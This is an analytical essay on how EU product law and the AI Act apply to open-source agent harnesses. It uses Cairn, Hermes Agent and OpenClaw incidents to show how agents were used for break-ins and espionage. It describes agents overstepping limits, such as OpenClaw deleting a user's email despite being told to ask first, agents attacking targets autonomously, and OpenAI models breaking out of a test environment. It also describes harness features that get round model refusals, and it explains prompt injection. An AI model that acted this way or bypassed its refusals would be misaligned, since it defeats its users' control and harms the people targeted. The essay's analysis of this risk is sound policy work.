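# Regulating open-source agent harnesses: intended purpose, legal roles and the duties of tool authors

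## What an agent harness is and why publishing one raises a legal question

An agent harness, or scaffold, is the software around an AI model that lets the model act. It gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results until the task is finished. Programmers have published many harnesses that anyone can run for free. Some manage an inbox or write code. Others look for ways to break into computer systems, which both paid security testers and thieves do.

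Publishing a free agent harness raises a legal question because the author usually never learns who runs it, on what, or why. European product law classifies many products by the use their maker intended, while criminal law is mostly concerned with what an individual meant to do.

### The model and the code around it

The model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls, according to a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). It can write a request to run a command, but another program, the harness, has to run it. The model and the harness together make an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) draws the same boundary, placing the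 model's weights (the numbers that training produces) outside the harness, along with whatever the agent works on, such as a company's code.

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word "harness" from Old French *harneis*, meaning armour and war gear, to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, and then to the "test harness" in which software engineers run code under controlled conditions. Engineers still use the word loosely for AI agents. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while others call everything except the model the "harness". Under Macedo's proposed test, a system is an agent harness, whichever model it uses, if it runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, gives the model tools that reach an outside environment, manages what text the model receives, and has at least one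 control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

A harness also adds substantially to what a model can do. Gertler and colleagues collect comparisons of the same model in different harnesses. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in the commercial Cursor, though the comparison did not control for computing effort. On another programming test, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with an optimised one. A harness can also restrain a model. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company ran preliminary experiments on their tendency to attack systems outside their assignment. The measured tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under its production harness and instructions, compared with its research set-up. Someone who publishes a harness is therefore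 giving strangers a tool with substantial effects, and those effects depend partly on the author's design choices.

### How the loop runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI whose harness is open source. When a user types a task, the harness puts it in a longer text, the prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the folder where the work will happen. The harness sends the prompt to the model and gets back either a final message for the user or a tool request, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command that displays a file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again, so that the model can take the output into account in its next response.

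The cycle stops when the model returns a message without a tool request. A harness can have other stopping rules, such as a time limit or a cap on the number of rounds, and the user can usually interrupt. One task may take hundreds of tool requests, so the prompt keeps growing towards the model's context window, the most text it can handle in a single call. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

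Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a routine example in which a user asks the company's coding agent to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The harness's author wrote code that can run more or less any command, and the user set the goal, but the model determined the steps. This makes it harder than with an ordinary tool to say whose act a given command was.

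### Instructions, tools, memory and permissions

Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components and illustrate them with a web research agent. Its instructions tell the model to prefer primary sources and flag conflicting evidence. Its tools let it search, open pages and write notes. Its memory keeps the list of sources and the findings so far. Its permissions let it search and read freely, but require the user's approval before it signs in anywhere or uploads a file. The remaining components handle planning, isolation from the rest of the machine, checks on the output and recovery from errors.

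An instruction and a permission can look alike but work very differently. An instruction is text in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow, while a permission is a rule in the harness's code that can block an action whatever the model writes. Krebs on Security (2026) describes what happened when Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Yue had instructed it to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting her email anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

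With an open-source harness, though, the user has the code and can rewrite both. Often the user doesn't need to rewrite any code. Codex lets the user replace its standing instructions through a settings file, and Claude Code has one mode that requires approval before every file edit and shell command and others that require it less often. A safeguard that an author builds into a free harness is therefore a default that protects careless users from accidents but that a determined user can remove.

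The published code does not include a model, so the user has to supply one. The user can pay a company that runs a model, and the harness then sends each prompt to that company over the internet. Alternatively, the user can choose an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's permission or supervision. Hugging Face notes that Claude Code and Codex are each closely tied to one company's models. Hermes Agent accepts any model, and even Codex can send its requests to any service that follows the same technical format. A company that sells access to a model can refuse a request or close an account, but a user running an open-weight model has no such company to deal with.

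### What a free licence gives away

"Open source" means more than code that anyone can read. The Open Source Initiative approves licences against *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), which requires a licence to let people change the program and pass on the result. The licence must not discriminate against any person or group, or restrict use "in a specific field of endeavor". An author therefore cannot put "for security testing only" into the licence and still properly call the program open source. The organisation acknowledges the consequence in its answers to common questions: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too" (Open Source Initiative). A licence may remind users of export laws that apply to them, but it may not make obeying those laws a condition of the licence.

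Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017) argues that a ban on misuse would not help even if the definition allowed one. "Hacking" covers clever repairs as well as break-ins, so the clause would be vague, and a company's programmers would have to ask their lawyers what it meant before they touched the code. The article also argues that a criminal who already risks prison will not be deterred by the prospect of breaching copyright. This last argument is strong on deterrence, but it leaves open whether such a clause could still serve as evidence of what the software's author meant.

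The Apache License 2.0 (*Apache License 2.0* in SPDX's public catalogue of licences) is a common choice. Each contributor gives everyone a "perpetual, worldwide" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, change and distribute the work. Anyone who passes the code on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. The author offers the work "as is", without warranty, and excludes liability to the user as far as the law allows. But the victim of an attack never accepted the licence, so its wording does not settle what the author might owe them.

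A fork is a copy of published code that someone else keeps, changes and distributes. The right to fork is permanent, and the way programmers store code makes it permanent in practice too. GitHub, the best-known host of open-source projects, explains in *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* that when an owner deletes a public project, the oldest active public fork takes its place as the project from which the others descend. If the owner makes the project private instead, the public forks stay public. People who downloaded the code also have copies on their own computers, where neither the author nor the host can reach them. The author can stop improving a harness and take down the original page, but cannot recall the copies other people already have.

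### One harness, three users

Suppose a programmer writes a harness, here called Gatehand, and publishes it under the Apache licence. Its instructions tell the model to look for weaknesses in a computer system and get in if possible. Its tools let the model list the services a machine offers over a network, try passwords and run commands. Its memory is a file of notes on what has worked so far. By default, Gatehand asks the user for approval before each login attempt, but the user can turn this off by changing one line in a settings file. The project's front page describes Gatehand as a tool for authorised security testing and for teaching. A user adds a model and a target's address, then types, "Get into this machine and list the data you can reach."

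A bank's security team runs Gatehand for a penetration test, an attack on a computer system that its owner has permitted in order to find weaknesses. A contract names the bank's machines and the dates of the work. A student runs Gatehand at home against a practice machine, a system deliberately built with security flaws for learners to exploit. A thief runs it against the bank without permission.

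The loop is the same for all three users. Gatehand lists the target's services, the model picks out an old login page and proposes a password, and Gatehand tries it. After a few rounds, Gatehand has a list of files. The security team puts the list in a report, the student hands it in as coursework, and the thief copies the customer records and sells them. Until Gatehand produces the list, the three runs differ only in the target and in whether its owner has given permission. The bank's team and the thief may even target the same machine, in which case the only difference is a signed contract that is not part of the software. Gatehand could require its user to confirm that the owner has agreed, but a thief can confirm falsely, or remove the check and publish a fork without it.

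Attackers already use AI (one compromised more than 600 security appliances in early 2026, according to Krebs on Security), so the thief is a realistic figure. The difficulty is deciding whose conduct to regulate. Under product law, the first thing to establish is the maker's intended purpose, and Gatehand's author honestly stated that it was for testing and teaching. Under criminal law, much depends on intent. The thief clearly intended to steal but may be untraceable or in a country that will not help, and the author intended no theft. Product law is concerned mainly with the maker and criminal law with the person who does the harm, and here the two are strangers.

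That does not fully clear the author of responsibility. Anyone who publishes a break-in tool can foresee that some people will misuse it, and much of the disagreement over harnesses is about whether foresight alone should create a duty. Those who say it should can point to the bank's customers, who bear the loss and had no say in the publication. But a duty that makes Gatehand harder to publish, or leads its author to keep it private, also burdens the security team and the student, who had the owner's permission.

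### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the product law most directly concerned with such software. The Council of the EU describes its four levels of risk: unacceptable uses such as social scoring, which the Act prohibits; high-risk uses such as recruitment and lending, which carry the heaviest duties; limited-risk systems such as chatbots, whose providers must give people certain information; and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters, which the Act does not regulate. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the preliminary view that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. The level of risk then depends on what the agent is used for. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent that summarises internal documents may carry few duties, but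 the same agent may become high-risk once a company connects it to hiring records and has it rank applicants. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Commission's reasoning starts from an agent that typically contains a general-purpose model, whereas Gatehand's author published it without any model.

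## How far the risk depends on who runs the harness

Gatehand's author could argue that a harness is only as dangerous as the person who runs it. That would be entirely true only if lawful and unlawful users ran the same code, the author's design choices had no effect on the likelihood or scale of harm, and an attack's power came from the model and the user, with little from the harness. The incidents of 2026 largely support the condition about shared code and count against the one about design. How much power a harness adds depends heavily on the model and the task.

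### Cairn and its users

Cairn is an open-source harness that sets several AI agents to work on one problem. The user writes a starting point and a goal in plain language, such as a company's web address and an instruction to get in, and can also add hints. According to Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, in *Inside Cairn* (2026), each agent posts its findings as "facts" and its next steps as "intents" on a board that all the agents can use. Fagerland thinks it is not entirely accurate to call Cairn a penetration-testing engine, because the same process can work towards other kinds of goal.

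Users steer Cairn through a control panel, a web page that lists their projects and shows the board. In October 2026 Fagerland used search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines to look for panels that anyone could open. More than 20 probably belonged to criminals. On a considerable number of others, security teams seemed to be running lawful penetration tests for clients. Fagerland does not name those teams but warns that they were endangering their clients, because an open panel can reveal passwords and the weaknesses that the agents have found.

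The search shows that both groups use the same program, but it does not show the proportion of each. It found only people who had left a panel open, and a careful thief or tester would have locked it. Fagerland also had to infer each owner's purpose from the panel's contents, such as the targets and the wording of the tasks.

The busiest criminal group wrote in Chinese and had more than 1,100 projects on 14 panels, aimed mostly at online shops and payment systems in the United States, Japan and Australia. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes what looks like the same campaign to one hacker. By mid-October the hacker's agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took about 23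 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI models cost about $5,000 in total, or about $50 per successful break-in.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that the hacker had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support pages. Another hacker whom Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data.

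Some of Cairn's other users seem to have wanted intelligence rather than money. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026 and found that the attackers gained access or took data at 10 of those organisations (*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors*, 2026). Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that seven of the targets were in semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence and four in human rights and civil society. At an American teachers' union, Cairn's log recorded access to more than a million member records. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran all 25 operations, and has moderate confidence that their purpose was intelligence-gathering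 linked to China.

*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) adds a Google report that attackers used Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector, and describes similar attacks with ARTEX, another free harness. Thieves, spies and authorised testers have therefore all used Cairn, though not exactly the same code. The attackers whom Unit 42 tracked ran their own fork, with attack skills that the public version lacks. One of their tasks also came with remote-access details for the target that someone had already collected.

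### A general assistant turned to attacks

The case of Hermes Agent, a general assistant harness from Nous Research, is closer to what Gatehand's author would like to argue. In July 2026, Unit 42 reported on a user in Zhuhai, China, who connected Hermes Agent to the Chinese model DeepSeek and directed it through Telegram. In one session in May, the agent chose targets and attempted attacks by itself. The user had sent a single instruction and left, according to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

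The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building automated workflows, and downloaded attack code that someone else had published. It found 84 installations and identified one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it required either automatic login or a public workflow, and the target had neither. The agent then compared ten product families and chose n8n, another workflow program, which had more than 25,000 installations in China. In a sample of about 100, it found three running vulnerable versions. The n8n attack required an upload form that worked without a login. One of the three systems had forms, but every form required a login, and a scan of more than 50 other systems found no open form. The session record ends there, without a break-in.

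The same user did better working by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. In all, the user had more than 460 targets. "Overall, they weren't very successful," Unit 42's Piazza told IT Brew. In its report, Unit 42 nevertheless calls the margin of failure narrow, because systems with weaker settings would have been open to both attacks. That is a fair reading, though it also means that routine precautions, taken without any knowledge of this user, were enough to stop the agent.

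Nous Research released Hermes Agent as an assistant, and a user turned it into an attack tool. The user created two of the three offensive skills that Unit 42 found, one for finding systems on the internet and one for attacking them. The third, for getting round a model's refusals, came with Hermes Agent. According to Unit 42, the harness also has no safety layer of its own. The attack was mostly the user's doing, but some of what made it easier came with the harness.

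### What the authors' defaults changed

Cairn's author, known online as le1xia0, has responded to the reports of misuse much as Gatehand's author might. According to Claims Journal, le1xia0 wrote on X that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful use "is not my intention".

Some of the project's own description fits that statement. SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, a summary of the project's page, lists mathematical proof among the possible uses and says that users must have explicit authorisation for whatever environment they run it in. But it also says that the project first proved itself on penetration testing. At a Tencent Cloud contest for AI penetration testers, where the organisers permitted the break-ins, Cairn was the only entrant to solve all 54 problems. An author can build a tool for authorised break-ins and sincerely say that it is not for hacking attacks.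 The statement is therefore a plausible account of what le1xia0 wanted, but it is little guide to how the published code behaves.

Cairn's standard instructions discourage the model from refusing tasks. An author could have a lawful reason for that choice, because a model without access to the contract between a bank and its testers may refuse work that the bank has paid for. But a refusal is also one of the few events that could stop a thief's attack before it reaches the target, and the default makes refusals less likely for every user, whatever the author intended. How much less likely is uncertain. None of the models in Unit 42's 25 operations refused, but the attackers had added their own instructions, so we cannot tell from their campaign what the models would have done under a more cautious default.

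The developer slabb read Cairn's source code and ran a copy, and reports in the blog post *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* (2026) that Cairn also ships without a login for its control panel. A login would protect the clients of lawful testers, because an open panel shows those clients' security weaknesses to any visitor, but it would not prevent thefts, because a thief would set a password. The missing login also helped investigators, because Fagerland and Amazon both discovered attacks through panels that the attackers had left open. The copy that Unit 42 studied did have a login page, so at least some users protect their panels.

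Hermes Agent similarly responded to a user's message by starting a file server in the user's home folder, which exposed access keys, target lists and records of the attacks to anyone who looked. This is how Unit 42 came to see the whole operation. The user was an attacker, but a bank's testing team could have exposed its client's secrets in the same way. A harness that confined the file server to a separate folder would have prevented the leak in either case.

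Of these defaults, discouraging refusals mainly makes attacks easier, while the missing login and the insecure file server mainly endanger the person running the harness and anyone whose data that person holds. An author can fix security faults like the last two without working out which users are criminals.

### OpenClaw and the well-meaning user

OpenClaw is a clearer test of the claim that only the user matters, because its best-known accidents happened to people who meant no harm. It began to delete the email of Summer Yue, an AI safety director, even though she had told it to ask first. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw compile a daily news digest and then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. It sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other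 contacts, and Boyd called the program "half-baked".

Boyd chose to connect OpenClaw to iMessage, and a more cautious user would not have. But the connection, as Boyd used it, did not limit whom the agent could message or how often. A harness could let an agent message only people the user has named, or stop it after ten messages in an hour. The model could not ignore these limits, because they would be permissions rather than instructions. Boyd's intentions were harmless throughout, so they cannot explain the difference between a news digest and 500 messages, but the model's behaviour and the harness's permissions can.

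Loose permissions also let outsiders misuse an agent. When an agent reads a web page or an email, the harness adds the text to the same prompt as the user's request. Someone who controls that text can hide instructions in it, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It lets a stranger who has never used the harness direct it for a while, even though neither the user nor the author intends any harm. The possible damage depends on what the harness lets the agent do without asking. An agent that can only read pages and take notes might produce a misleading summary, while one that can also send files might give away the user's documents.

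This weakens the claim about users in a way that the Cairn attacks do not. One can argue that a thief would have found another tool if Cairn had not been available. But Yue and Boyd were not trying to do damage, and with tighter permissions they would probably have suffered little or none.

### How much a harness adds

The people behind the Cairn attacks contributed little skill to each break-in. Amazon's case is the most detailed. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes how a user gave Cairn a list of addresses at East Asian universities and a three-word goal. At one university, the agents spent 16 hours on a single server without success. They then collected about 80 real usernames from public sources and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, which also failed. Finally,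 they found a previously unreported flaw in a program for analysing medical images, and went from mapping out the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The user stepped in for only one session, to direct the agents to a second university's network.

Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, quotes Amazon's CJ Moses as saying that the agents adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step". Unit 42's November report found that automation had raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. That finding describes the 25 operations Unit 42 examined, which relied on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Amazon's case complicates the finding because the agents discovered an apparently new flaw.

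If the user's skill matters less, the capability must come from the model, the harness or the combination. Researchers can separate their effects by running one model in several harnesses and comparing the scores. Most such studies have used programming tests, and their results differ widely.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results in which researchers changed only the harness, and some of the gaps are large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, which specialises in programming, and 34% with a more general harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults in real software. For models that appeared there with at least two harnesses, the typical (median) gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 percentage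 points. For harnesses that appeared with several models, the typical gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. By that measure, the choice of harness mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

The leaderboard is an imperfect source, however. Teams chose their own pairings of harness and model, and when a team later resubmitted the same pairing, the score typically moved by 5.4 points. A statistical model that estimated the effects of harness and model together put the range across harnesses at 37.6 points and the range across models at 47.9, which reverses their order.

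Newer models seem to depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a harness of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. The tenfold improvement that Gertler and colleagues cite for GPT-4 fits this pattern, since GPT-4 is older still. A capable model can apparently work out for itself what an older model needed the harness to arrange.

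The most careful of these comparisons also found the smallest effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, under the same rules. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. The models were all recent and run at their highest settings, and the harnesses were all competent general-purpose ones, so the low figures may not hold for a wider range of models or harnesses. Even among these harnesses, one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one than in the other two.

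Programming may also be an unusually easy case for a plain harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The figure was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on a test of using websites, though the second figure is very uncertain. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness setting on a customer-service test moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points, but each setting was tested on only 15 tasks, so the difference is four tasks. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a more substantial comparison by Starace of five models and three harnesses on a test of general assistance, in which a single model's score varied by up to 28 points.

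Breaking into a network is probably more like those varied tasks than like repairing a known fault, since the agent has to explore an unfamiliar system and recover from many failed attempts. Direct evidence on attacks is more limited. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports that the security vendor Lasso found harnesses could influence performance in simulated attacks as much as the model did. Cairn's result in the Tencent contest also suggests that the harness matters, but the other entrants may have used different models, so we can't tell how much Cairn itself contributed.

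Success rates also leave out cost, which matters to an attacker. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text by which suppliers charge) for each solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, although another model's usage barely changed. If attacks behaved like programming tasks, a thief with $5,000 to spend could attempt about twice as many sites by running Kimi K3 in the first harness. The number of victims could then double even though the agents were no more skilled.

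The other is attention, because a person attacking by hand can work on only a few targets at a time. The attackers in Unit 42's November report made attempts on 19 organisations within two weeks, and some operations ran for more than 50 hours. Keeping many agents working for days, with a shared record of what has failed, is largely the harness's contribution, and a test that scores one task at a time does not measure it.

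The model still limits what any harness can achieve. Thirteen of those 25 operations used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. The attackers also behaved as if the model mattered, running eight operations on a lighter version of DeepSeek and apparently switching to a stronger version, with the same harness, for targets that had resisted. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that open-weight models are approaching the best models in ability, and that their combination with tools like Cairn is seriously harming organisations.

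A harness adds nearly everything compared with having none, but a particular harness may add little to a strong model's success rate compared with the next free one, at least in programming. An author can fairly say that withdrawing one harness would leave a determined attacker with good substitutes. The author's choices can still have an effect, because many users keep whatever they download, and a harness that is cheaper to run or more persistent can let an attacker reach more targets.

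### Risk from the user, the design and the model

One way to divide the risk between the user, the harness's design and the model is to ask what would change if only one of them were different. Risk from the user is whatever would disappear if someone else ran the same harness with the same model, as with Gatehand's thief and the bank's security team. Risk from the design is whatever would change if the same person ran a differently written harness. This includes Boyd's 500 messages, the clients' secrets on open panels and some of the cost of each break-in. Risk from the model is whatever would change if the user connected a different one, and it depends on the model's skill and its readiness to refuse. The Hermes Agent user tried several models, and Unit 42 thinks the suppliers' controls on the Western ones probably helped push the user towards DeepSeek.

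These factors interact, so they can't be treated as shares of a fixed total. A thief with an excellent harness may still get nowhere with a weak model, and a strong model can do little in a harness that only lets it read. The relative importance of each factor also depends on the kind of harm. In a theft, the user's intention determines whether there is an attack, and the design and the model affect how far it gets. In an accident, the user's intention explains almost nothing. The target's defences matter in both the Cairn and the Hermes Agent cases, but neither the author nor the user of a harness controls them.

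The claim that danger depends on the user is therefore strongest for deliberate attacks and weakest for accidents. It is harder to apply to forks, because the user is sometimes also a designer. When the attackers described by Unit 42 added their own attack skills to Cairn, they became responsible for that part of the design. But le1xia0 chose the standard instructions that discourage refusals, which reached everyone who downloaded the public version.

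## Intended purpose: how the maker's stated use decides the rules

Cairn's author has said publicly that the harness was not designed for attacks. Such a statement can have legal effects in European product law, because a maker's declared use for a product largely decides which rules apply to it. The EU AI Act took this method from older laws on machines and medical devices. The method usually makes it clear which rules apply to a harness built for one job, though the result may be surprising for an attack tool. It is much less clear which rules apply to a general assistant.

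### From machines and medical devices to AI

No maker can test a product for every use a buyer might think of. EU product law therefore lets the maker declare the product's intended purpose, meaning what it is for, and requires the product to be safe when people use it that way.

In medical device law, the intended purpose also decides how strict the rules are. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 and its replacement, Regulation 2017/745, sort devices into classes I to III. Makers can assess most class I devices themselves, while an independent body has to examine devices in the higher classes. Authorities determine a device's purpose from its label, instructions and sales materials. A wristband sensor sold for counting steps becomes a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting an irregular heartbeat instead, and the maker then needs clinical evidence that it works.

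Under this method, a maker knows its duties before the first sale, and an inspector can check them against documents. A law based on what a product can do would cover far more products, since almost any computer can display an X-ray. The drawback is that the maker writes most of the evidence of intended purpose.

Foreseeable misuse makes up for some of this. The Machinery Directive of 2006 required makers to consider uses that go against the instructions but may result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, workers reach into running machines to clear a jam, so the maker has to fit a guard or a switch that stops the blades. The typical cases involve haste or carelessness. Product law does not ordinarily expect a drill's maker to prevent a burglar from using it to open a safe, even though that use is predictable too.

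### The AI Act's two definitions

The AI Act defines both ideas. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence is what the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation, so unstated intentions do not count. If Gatehand's author secretly wanted thieves to use it but never wrote or said so, its intended purpose would still be authorised testing and teaching. A careless advertisement can also give a system a purpose that its provider never had in mind. The word "statements" probably also covers an author's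 public posts about a harness.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems matters for agents because they read web pages and exchange messages with other agents. The definition is not limited to accidents, so on its wording a thief's use of Gatehand to attack a bank is a foreseeable misuse. After the Cairn attacks, a similar tool's author would struggle to argue otherwise. Whether the author must address such misuse depends on the harness's risk class.

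### From purpose to risk class

A provider starts with Article 5, which prohibits certain practices. If none of the prohibitions applies, the provider turns to Article 6, which sets out two ways a system can be high-risk.

One route, through product safety, applies to products that fall under an EU safety law listed in Annex I and need an independent assessment. It covers an AI system that is itself such a product, or that the provider intends as a safety component of one. A safety component is a part that protects people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

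The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries mostly describe systems "intended to be used" for a particular task, so whether a system is covered depends on the provider's stated purpose.

Under an exception in Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work.

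The main official guidance on these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

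Foreseeable misuse matters mainly after a system has been classified. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks of the system's intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also study what happens after the system goes on sale and adopt measures against the risks.

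One clause on measures refers only to the risks of intended use, while a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated throughout the process. The later paragraph is probably the better guide, since evaluating misuse would serve little purpose if the provider could then ignore it. Either way, Article 9(3) limits the process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Articles 13 and 14 also mention foreseeable misuse, in connection with instructions and human oversight, but they too apply only to high-risk systems.

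The 2026 amendments made foreseeable misuse relevant outside the high-risk category in one case. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices, the newest of which concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

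A provider breaks this prohibition if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. The provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification. Authorities have to consider foreseeable misuse when they judge the safeguards, so the maker of an image generator can't rely on a disclaimer. The introduction to the amending law, in the Official Journal of the European Union, suggests safeguards such as refusal training and content filters. It also allows for differences in how providers release their systems, including open-source releases. Lawmakers can therefore write a rule that reaches beyond the stated purpose, as they did for abusive images, but there is no equivalent rule for break-ins.

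### A harness for ranking job applicants

Suppose a company sells a harness with a model already connected, which clearly makes it an AI system, and advertises it for ranking job applicants. The agent reads each CV, compares it with the job description and gives the employer a ranked list.

Employment is one of the eight areas in Annex III, and point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. For this reason, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for providers, classifies an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk. None of the nine prohibitions covers this use, and the harness is not part of a product under the safety laws in Annex I.

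The company could not use the exception by arguing that the ranking only prepares for a recruiter's decision, because ranking applicants on their personal data is profiling. In its draft examples, the European Commission also denies the exception to a similar system that recommends candidates to employers and vacancies to jobseekers, because the recommendations directly affect which candidates the employers see. Having a person approve each list would not help either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the risk class because it does not change the system's purpose.

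Since the harness is high-risk, its provider must consider misuse. A recruiter might reject everyone below tenth place without opening a CV, or a manager might run the ranking on existing staff to choose whom to dismiss. The provider can't prevent all such misuse, but it can make the harness show the reasons for each score and reject files that are not job applications, and it can warn buyers about both practices. Article 9 requires such measures where they are reasonable.

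### A harness for penetration tests

Now suppose the same company sells Gatehand, again with a model connected, and advertises it for authorised security testing.

Breaking into computers is not among the nine prohibited practices. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and a few attack tools might fall under the first. For example, a version of Gatehand that wrote emails to trick people into revealing their passwords might do so if significant harm was reasonably likely. But the Gatehand described so far tries passwords and looks for flaws in software, without manipulating anyone.

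Gatehand is also not a safety component. The closest area in Annex III is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the running of services such as electricity and water. A power company might buy Gatehand to test its own network, but the draft guidelines distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that systems used solely for cybersecurity fall outside this area. Gatehand is therefore not high-risk, and Article 9 does not require its provider to consider the thief.

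Gatehand's ability to break into a bank does not make it high-risk, but an extra feature could. Suppose it also sent test emails to the bank's employees, recorded who fell for them and ranked those employees for their managers. The ranking could bring it under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour.

This makes more sense given that Annex III mainly covers uses in which organisations make important decisions about people or run services that people depend on. The duties help those organisations do so safely and fairly. A thief would ignore them, and criminal law already prohibits the theft. But the gap is still a problem, because the Act's main method of making designers consider misuse does not apply to a kind of product whose misuse is very easy to foresee.

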